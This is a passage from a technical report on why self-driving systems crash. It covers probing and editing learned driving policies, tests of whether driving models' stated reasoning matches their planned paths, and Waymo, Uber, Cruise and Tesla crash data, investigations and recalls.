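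Each layer of a network converts its input into a new set of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one particular fact from those numbers, in this case where a vehicle would be one, two, three or four seconds later. The researchers divided a 100-by-100-metre square around the ego vehicle into 64 cells. For each cell, the probe multiplies the layer's numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, then predicts the cell with the highest total. Training the probe leaves the policy unchanged. A second probe, trained on the raw input, provides a baseline. If the first probe is more accurate, the difference comes from the policy's processing of that input.

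The researchers first checked how driving improved with data, using scenes the policies had not trained on.

| Policy | Training scenes | Reached destination | Hit a vehicle | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 30% | 18.3% | 35.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,000 | 54% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 71% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | 59% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
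| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 49% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 99% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

The cloned policy stopped improving at about 20,000 training scenes. Beyond that number, it collided about as often in its training scenes as in new ones, like the self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues. As with that policy, the cloned policy's small network (1.4 million parameters) may have held it back.

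Its predictions of other vehicles also levelled off. For positions one second ahead, the probe's F1 score exceeded the raw-input baseline's by 0.02 with 100 scenes, 0.07 with 10,000 and 0.06 with 80,000. The probe's score stayed below 0.10 for other vehicles, compared with over 0.50 for the ego vehicle's future position. The score weights all 64 cells equally, so mistakes in rarely occupied cells lower it considerably. With more data, the policy got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it did not clearly favour nearby vehicles that were approaching over those moving away.

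As training grew from 100 to 10,000 scenes, the reinforcement-learning policy's rate of vehicle collisions fell by three-quarters, but the probe's advantage for positions four seconds ahead also fell, from 0.06 to about zero. The policy may have had little need for predictions that far ahead, or it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

### Driving on an empty road

Jeon and colleagues removed random fractions of the traffic from 10,000 scenes. When the ego vehicle drove alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its destination, even though driving should be easier without other vehicles.

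They conclude that the policies rely partly on the presence of other vehicles, which would be a form of causal confusion. They also note that the recordings contain little driving without other traffic, so empty roads may be a coverage gap. The problem shrank as the training set grew, which fits a coverage gap, but more data could also have weakened the policies' reliance on other vehicles.

### The last second before a collision

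The researchers compared the probe's signal in each cell shortly before collisions with its average over whole drives, to find out when a policy detects the vehicle it is about to hit. In the cloned policy, the signal was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became strong close to the ego vehicle only in the last second (10 steps). At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in that time, while the car in the parked-van example needed about 21 metres to stop.

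The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, although it had so few collisions that much of its map is blank.

Part of this pattern comes from looking only at collisions. A policy that predicts a conflict early and brakes usually avoids the collision, so most of the crashes studied are ones it failed to predict. Comparing them with close calls that ended safely would show whether early signals of a conflict help prevent crashes. Some crashes may also have begun with a sudden move by the other driver that nobody could have predicted two seconds ahead.

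### Changing a prediction and watching the plan

A probe can find information that the policy never uses. Jeon and colleagues therefore edited the policy's internal prediction for one vehicle and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed. The edit is

g′ = g + (α / |S|) × Σ w_s

Here g is the set of 128 numbers that represents the other vehicle in an early layer. The probe uses the weights w_s to recognise the chosen cell at a future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the edit. Adding these weights shifts the representation towards one that places the vehicle in that cell. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and another probe reads the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

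In some scenes, the researchers altered the policy's prediction, for example so that it put the other vehicle on the ego vehicle's path, to see whether the plan would adapt. In other scenes, where the prediction was wrong, they corrected it to see whether the plan would improve.

| Policy | Plan adapted to an altered prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
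| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in about 62% of cases, which is good evidence that these policies use their predictions of other vehicles. The cloned policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where the new prediction made that the right response, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 where it should have.

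The corrections matter most for explaining collisions, but there were only 34 of them. They improved the plan in 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 74%. The perfect result for reinforcement learning comes from only five cases, so it is compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. As a control, the researchers also set some predictions to random cells. This left the plan unchanged in some examples and made it worse in others, but they give no overall rate.

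The experiment also measured only a decoded plan, and nobody let the edited policy steer the car to see whether it avoided the crash. Each cell of the plan is 12.5 metres wide, so a car can hit or miss a pedestrian within the same cell.

In 14 of the 34 cases, giving the policy a better prediction did not improve its plan. In two examples from SMART, correcting the other vehicle's direction made the ego vehicle's plan turn the wrong way. The fault in such cases may lie in a step after prediction, or the edit may not have changed the prediction in a way the rest of the network could use.

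### Comparing stated actions with planned paths

Models that write out their reasoning state an action before they output a path, so the two can be compared. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated action matches the path. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the revised version covers ten reasoning models.

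The KITScenes LongTail data set has 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-west Germany. It focuses on uncommon driving situations, such as construction zones, accidents, closed roads, snow, heavy rain and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. In one scene, the right side of the lane is closed ahead. A model's written plan was to slow down and steer slightly left, but it then output a path that went straight on at the same speed.

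The coherence measure works in four steps:

1. Take the stated acceleration and steering for the first three seconds of the plan, and again for the last two seconds, which gives four actions.
2. Convert each passage of text into a vector z, and choose the action c whose reference vector μ_c points in the most similar direction, meaning the one with the highest cos(z, μ_c). There are five possible accelerations and five possible steering actions.
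3. Use fixed thresholds to sort the planned path into the same actions. At up to 60 km/h, for example, a path that ends less than half a metre to the side counts as straight.
4. Calculate the share of the four actions that match.

The path itself gets a separate score from 0 to 10, based on its similarity to reference paths. A path like the expert's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the driving instruction scores 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points, and a path that matches none of the references scores at most 3.5.

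The four driving models that reason averaged between 3.13 and 5.06 on this score, compared with 2.74 to 3.52 for three models that do not. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. That holds for three of the four, but AutoVLA, at 3.13, did worse than two of the models without reasoning. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the advantage.

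### When the stated action is better than the path

All four executed actions matched the stated ones in 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard. The highest average for a single action among the ten models, when they reasoned in English, was 77%. A model that carried out each stated action independently at that rate would carry out all four only 35% of the time.

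To find out which side of a disagreement was right, the researchers used a simple mathematical model of a car's motion to convert the stated actions directly into a path. At low speed, for instance, "decelerate slightly" becomes braking at about 1.3 metres per second squared. The last column of the table gives the share of scenarios, excluding ties, in which the stated actions produced the better path.

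| Model | All four actions match | Score of its own path | Score of its stated actions | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
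| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

Executing the stated actions raised the average score of eight models. The gain for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash was no larger than the variation between runs. Molmo2-ER, which had the worst paths and often just copied the car's past movement into its answer, gained the most.

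Wagner and colleagues describe most of these models as good planners with bad decoders, where the decoder is the part that turns a plan into a path. But part of the gain may come from the motion model, which the researchers had tuned on 500 recordings from the same data set, while the ten models had no training on this data. A useful control would be to sort each model's own path into the same set of actions and run those through the motion model. If that also raised the score, some of the gain would be due to the smoother, better-tuned path and not to the stated plan.

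The Alpamayo models are exceptions. They had the best paths of all ten models, and executing their stated actions instead usually made the results worse.

### Parsing and open-loop testing

The disagreement is meaningful only if the classifier read the text correctly. Wagner and colleagues report that it recognised paraphrased actions with an average accuracy of 0.95 across English, Spanish and Chinese, slightly better than a much larger language model trained to judge driving answers. Accepting the classifier's second choice as well changed most models' scores only slightly, so near-synonyms are not the main cause of the disagreement. When a model's path was unreadable, they replaced it with one of constant speed and direction.

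These checks are more convincing for models that followed a prompt with a separate field for each action. The Alpamayo models usually write a single sentence, which may not mention all four actions, but the classifier always chooses the closest label. Actions the models never stated could therefore explain some of their low coherence and some of the poor results from executing their "stated" actions.

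The test is also open-loop. The researchers answer that they chose scenes in which the car has to respond to its surroundings rather than the reverse, and that several reference paths allow for more than one good manoeuvre. On simulated drives, their score correlated with closed-loop driving scores at 0.59. The usual measure, distance from the expert's path, had a weaker correlation of −0.45 (negative because a larger distance is worse). But the new score still accounts for only about a third of the variation in closed-loop scores, so a better score does not establish that carrying out the stated actions would prevent collisions.

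### Removing or replacing the reasoning

If the written reasoning controls the path, removing the reasoning should change the driving. Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the path decoder or stopped the model from generating it. Without the reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5's score rose from 4.69 to 4.81, Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10 and AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.30, while OneVL's fell from 3.91 to 3.85. They also raised the randomness of the two Alpamayo models' text until it became nonsense. The text's coherence dropped much more than the quality of the paths, probably because the path decoder also has direct access to the camera images.

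Given this result, Alpamayo's lead on rare scenes evidently does not depend on the model reading its own text while driving. Learning to reason may still have improved the network during training, or the lead may come from better data and a better decoder. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in 200 samples from Alpamayo models, that further training by reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

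Manalu and colleagues confirmed the mismatch with a simpler test. Whenever a model's output included a stated direction, left or right, they checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. These figures may exaggerate the problem for minor manoeuvres, because on a road that bends right, a path with a small nudge to the left could still end on the right and count as a contradiction.

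They also rewrote the decision in each trace, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The largest effect, in Alpamayo 1.5, was about 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's paths moved more when the text was missing than when its meaning changed. A model's path can therefore match its stated direction without depending much on the statement, presumably because the model produces both from the same images.

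In an experiment at Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect. In *VLADriveBench*, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning during closed-loop drives in CARLA. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made the ego vehicle travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. On another route, the model wrote about nonexistent speed bumps and animals, got stuck, and did not finish any of the four trials. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

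The two sets of results are compatible if the text matters most when the images give little guidance. CARLA's images look different from the real recordings that Alpamayo trained on, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They also found that a model's actions can match its text without depending on the text's meaning. ORION's actions usually matched its text, but shuffling the words of a substituted text did not change its effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. A mismatch between text and action can also be harmless, as when Alpamayo's text sometimes still called for braking near a hazard after the car had slowed to a crawl.

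### Hazards identified but not avoided

*ReasonPlan* (2025) describes two collisions in which a model had identified the hazard. The model is built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It first writes out the road layout, traffic signs, critical objects and intended manoeuvre, and then outputs a path as text. In one simulated drive, it identified nearby obstacles but did not avoid them. In the other, it detected a vehicle approaching from behind and started to change lanes, but did not finish in time and crashed.

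Writing down hazards generally helped this model. A version trained without the critical-objects step had a driving score of 44.0 on ten test routes, compared with 57.8 for the version with it. But a model can identify a hazard and still make a mistake afterward. In the lane-change crash, the model may have misjudged how soon the other vehicle would arrive, chosen to change lanes when it should have waited, or made a sound choice and then moved across too slowly.

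The researchers blame the training method, because the model learned only from recorded driving and never from the results of its own actions. If they are right, the crashes result at least partly from a coverage gap. They did not test this explanation by training the model on its own failures, and two examples cannot show how common such crashes are.

### Three kinds of reasoning error

"Reasoning error" therefore covers at least three failures: predicting a hazard too late, choosing a wrong plan, and failing to carry out a right one, as when a car plans to brake but outputs a path at full speed. These failures need different repairs. A better path decoder might fix the third, but it would not help a car that failed to foresee a pedestrian stepping out.

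The evidence for late prediction comes from small policies that receive exact positions. The signal for the other vehicle appears about a second before impact, and correcting a wrong prediction sometimes improves the plan. SAFER's crashes fit this pattern, because its risk predictor rated most of the fatal plans low-risk until the end. Nobody has run the equivalent test on large vision-language-action models, so it is unknown whether they have the same weakness.

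Evidence of planning errors is more scattered. Correcting predictions did not always improve plans, and Alpamayo 1.5 stopped in CARLA because its reasoning was wrong, although the mistake began with objects that did not exist. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which road users affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths that models planned for changed scenes, so a model that explains a scene well may still plan badly.

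The evidence is broadest for models failing to carry out their plans, since eight of ten models improved when a simple motion model executed their stated actions. The main weakness of this evidence is that all of the results are open-loop.

Any of the three can still begin with a coverage gap. More than 80% of the Waymo trajectories that Jeon and colleagues used were straight or otherwise ordinary, so their policies had few chances to learn the early signs of a collision. General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of text about roadworks, but probably on few examples of a car's path written as a list of coordinates. A model can therefore have enough training data to choose the right action but too little to turn it into motion. Retraining only the path decoder on rare scenes would test this. If its paths then followed the stated actions, missing examples had been at least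 part of the cause.

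## Crash records, investigations and recalls on public roads

Most evidence from public roads consists of crash rates for whole fleets and investigations of single events. The rates cover far more driving but provide little information about why a car crashed. Investigations are more informative about causes, but they depend heavily on what the company discloses.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes on those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

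| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which requires operators of automated vehicles to report even minor contact. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

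That last adjustment relies on national estimates, but without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate of about 2.6 per million miles. For both its own cars and human drivers, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

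The percentage reduction in injury rate relative to human drivers depends on the local human drivers as well as on the robotaxis. Waymo's injury rate is higher in Atlanta (0.81) than in Phoenix (0.56), but the reduction is larger in Atlanta (87% against 71%) because the human rate there is more than three times as high.

Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Waymo acknowledges that it does not adjust for time of day, that it has too few miles to report deaths separately, and that its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. A car can therefore beat the benchmark without matching an attentive driver. Waymo says a crash rate for attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for the miles they drive.

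Outside researchers have found a difference in the same direction. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurers' safety institute IIHS, describes a review of 736 public-road crashes with automated driving engaged. The reviewers judged only 22% serious enough for a police report. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of about 1.3 per million miles. A separate insurance study that Waymo cites found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

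### What the rates leave out

The 82% figure does not separate the remaining crashes by cause, such as coverage gaps, reasoning errors or other people's driving. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault and publishes no fault information because it considers fault a legal question. Its breakdown of injury crashes by type provides limited evidence about their causes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
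|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The figures do not show how often the Waymo was the car behind. If most of these crashes involved a human driver running into a stopped robotaxi, neither a coverage gap nor a reasoning error in the robotaxi would explain them, unless it had stopped for no good reason.

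Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, so a fault that appears in one release and disappears in another barely changes the total. The total excludes two of the problems that led to recalls. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, and the comparison leaves out the freeways where Waymo cars drove into work zones.

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened under similar conditions. Vehicles with automated driving had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns. The dawn and dusk result could be due to cameras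 working poorly in dim light or to training data with too little driving at those hours.

The odds are also hard to interpret because the study had no mileage figures. For example, human drivers might have 100 crashes, four of them at dawn, while automated vehicles have 20 over the same distance, two at dawn. The automated vehicles would then have half as many dawn crashes, but the odds that a crash happened at dawn would be 2.7 times as high for them. The vehicles in the study are also from an earlier generation.

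Coding crash reports by cause would be more direct, but the reports contain little information about causes. The IIHS reviewers sorted theirs by severity. For example, a report to NHTSA on an April 2026 freeway collision in Daly City, California, gives the Waymo's lane and speed (65 mph) and describes another car passing it on the right. Classifying the cause would also require knowing when the software detected the other car and what it predicted that car would do.

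### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Investigations of individual events sometimes include this information. But the agencies do not classify causes as coverage gaps or reasoning errors, and companies rarely disclose which decisions come from a trained network and which from hand-written rules. The classifications here are therefore inferences.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

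| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an imminent collision and began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 seconds | Warned the safety operator and began to slow down |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms.

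The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. With the reaction delay and braking assumed in the parked-van example, it needed about 37 metres to stop. The car was still about 50 metres from her when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and about 23 metres away when the software detected the danger.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

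Discarding the positions fits this report's definition of a reasoning error, because the system had measured her movement but did not use it. The missing provision for jaywalking is a gap in knowledge, but it seems to have been in the design rather than the training data, so more recordings might not have filled it. Uber later replayed the event in simulation with revised software, which would have started braking about four seconds before impact. The sensors had therefore collected enough information to avoid the crash, although the replay tested several software changes together.

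### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for a report that Cruise published in January 2024. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its planned response to a side impact was to move out of traffic. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them as part of a person.

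Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, so the main fault seems to be the system's description of the scene. A reasoning error is also possible, because the car had hit something in front of it just as a pedestrian disappeared from view, and a careful driver would have suspected that she was under the car. A coverage gap is also plausible, because very few recordings are likely to show a person thrown in front of a car by another vehicle.

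Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay in place after a similar collision. This change could prevent another dragging, but it does not establish which explanation was right.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving as a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so its crashes also involve a driver who did not intervene in time. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether the system could detect and respond to poor visibility, which is mainly a question about perception.

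NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Tesla cars. It had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or entering opposing lanes. In six of them, a car ran a red light and then crashed. Several incidents had occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla then took action.

Repeated failures at one intersection suggest that the system had trouble with the intersection's layout or lights. It could have misread the signal or applied one lane's signal to another. An outside observer cannot distinguish either mistake from a correct reading of the signal followed by a decision to go. Tesla uses a network that turns camera images into driving commands, so investigators have fewer intermediate results to examine.

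In an earlier recall, in 2022, Tesla disabled a feature that let about 54,000 cars roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had built the feature deliberately, so the behavior was caused by neither a coverage gap nor a reasoning error.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the incident that prompted an investigation in October 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped but then drove around the front of the bus. According to NHTSA, it passed close to students getting off, then continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

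Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing on the form that manufacturers use to report defects to NHTSA, describes how this could happen:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The software has features that keep it from blocking priority vehicles, a group that includes school buses. While the car was waiting, the software concluded that it might be in the way of the bus or another such vehicle.
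3. It then "reasoned that it should proceed", although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This is the closest any of these official documents comes to describing a reasoning error. The car responded to the bus, so it had apparently detected the bus and applied the rule. It then put a less important duty ahead of a more important one. Language models did worst on conflicts like this in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

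However, the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The wrong decision began with a wrong prediction about the bus. Waymo does not disclose whether it retrained a network, changed the training data or rewrote rules. If a new prediction network was trained on too few examples of buses waiting for children, there was also a coverage gap.

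The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. By 17 November, every car had new software that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

The Austin school district reported five more violations in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By 24 November, the district had documented 19 in total, according to an NHTSA official's email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The NTSB is investigating Austin incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026 and has added one from 25 March, as Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. None of the roughly two dozen Austin incidents up to January was a collision,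 according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

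The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. With the same number of incidents in both periods, the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. The fix was still incomplete, as Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Human drivers also break this rule often. Austin's schools reported thousands of violations in one school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet.

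The fix dealt with cases where a car stops and its software then wrongly determines that the car is in the way. A car might also pass a bus because its software fails to recognise the stop arm or misidentifies which lanes have to stop. If the later incidents followed the original pattern, the new priority was too weak. A coverage gap would be more likely if they involved unfamiliar buses or road layouts.

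### Flooded lanes, a hidden officer and a child

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could cause them to hit roadway barriers, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*. The company filed at least four more recalls in 2026.

| Filed in 2026 | Problem | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | 3,791 | Limits on driving in bad weather and updated maps, with a final fix still in development |
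| June | Driving at speed into freeway work zones | 3,871 | New software on all cars by 29 June |
| November | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended, with a final fix still in development |
| November | Responding wrongly to hand signals at intersections | 4,488 | New software on all cars by 6 November |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the flood recall, which concerns roads with higher speed limits. The car detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross but does not stop, so a complete failure to see the water does not explain the fault. The software may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface, or rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than continuing. Underestimating the depth could come from a lack of training examples, while misjudging the danger of stopping would be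 a reasoning error or a poor weighting of the risks. The interim remedy, as NHTSA describes it, limits where and when the cars drive, so its success would not show which fault was responsible.

Waymo's hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car probably stopped as directed, lost sight of the officer and then drove into the intersection.

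If so, the car had recognised the signal but acted as if the order to stop had ended once the officer was out of view, which fits a reasoning error. A coverage gap is also possible, because training on recordings of drivers who keep waiting when a truck hides the officer might have prevented the collision. The Uber and Cruise systems likewise lost important information about a person they had already detected.

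On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time, when other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had minor injuries. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school* that conditions were clear and dry.

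NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at that hour. As in the parked-van example, the software may have underestimated the chance of a hidden child because of a coverage gap, or it may have estimated that chance correctly but made a reasoning error by not slowing down enough. The collision may also have been unavoidable at any reasonable speed. Investigators would need the car's speed and its internal estimates to determine which explanation is right.

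### Freeway work zones, April to June 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. By May 2026, its cars had entered freeway work zones at least 13 times, with no reported collisions or injuries.

The first version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, cars did not recognise signs for a closed ramp and drove past them into planned work zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an active work zone. One passenger said the lanes seemed to be merging as the car approached, according to The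 Washington Times (2026).

Waymo says the May events happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

The Phoenix events fit a failure of perception or a coverage gap. Freeway driving was new to the service, and closed ramps are a small part of it. In the Bay Area, if a car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid another hazard, it would have ranked the dangers wrongly. The software may have made a reasoning error or correctly followed badly chosen priorities, like a policy that collects more reward by taking risks. The 13 events are not independent, because the cars in each group ran similar software and may have met the same closure.

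According to Waymo's amended filing of 2 July, the cars received new software between 16 and 29 June that recognises work zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also introduced procedures to identify planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. Because Waymo made so many changes at once, it would have been impossible to tell which of the two faults had mattered more, even if the fix had worked completely.

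### Why the freeway problem came back

Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers. Again there were no collisions or injuries. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their repeated entry into active work zones an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 cars.

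One possible reason is that the closures were of a different kind. Waymo attributes the November recall to "unusual circumstances", and road crews can close a lane with many combinations of cones, signs, barrels and trucks. If the June software recognised work zones mainly by the features of the spring closures, it could have missed closures that looked different. In simulated tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, removing only the cones or only the warning sign made a planner fail. If this explanation is right, the June fix closed one coverage gap but left others for rarer kinds of closure.

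The new priorities may also have been too narrow. Engineers can raise the priority of a work zone relative to a stopped car or debris, but the software may still respond wrongly to a combination they did not consider. The school-bus fix, which also changed the priority between two goals, was incomplete.

Alternatively, the fix may have reduced the rate of incidents. There were 11 incidents in about six weeks in the autumn, compared with at least 13 in the spring, and the later recall covered 16% more cars. Without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the rate rose or fell. The June recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall includes the sixth generation, so some of the autumn incidents may have involved a system that the earlier recall did not cover.

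Waymo could compare the first two explanations by replaying the autumn recordings in simulation with the closures marked on the car's map. If the car stayed out of the closed lanes, the original fault was probably a failure to recognise the closures. If it entered anyway, the fault lay in its priorities or its choice of path. Engineers could then add examples of closures to the training data and repeat the original test without the marked map to see whether a coverage gap had caused the recognition failure.

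The Waymo car tried to overtake the police during a traffic break, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan, who first encountered one after moving to California, was confused but slowed down and stayed behind the police. The lights and weaving give an attentive driver enough reason to hold back, so the Waymo car's attempt to pass may have been a reasoning error even if its training data contained no traffic breaks.

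## Trials of remedies and what they show about the causes

Waymo combined its freeway fixes, but researchers who use a simulator can test a single remedy by adding it, rerunning the same situations and counting the collisions again. If adding something prevents a collision, its absence was part of the cause. But many remedies add more than one thing, and some prevent collisions mainly by slowing the car down.

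### Stored experience and a collision predictor

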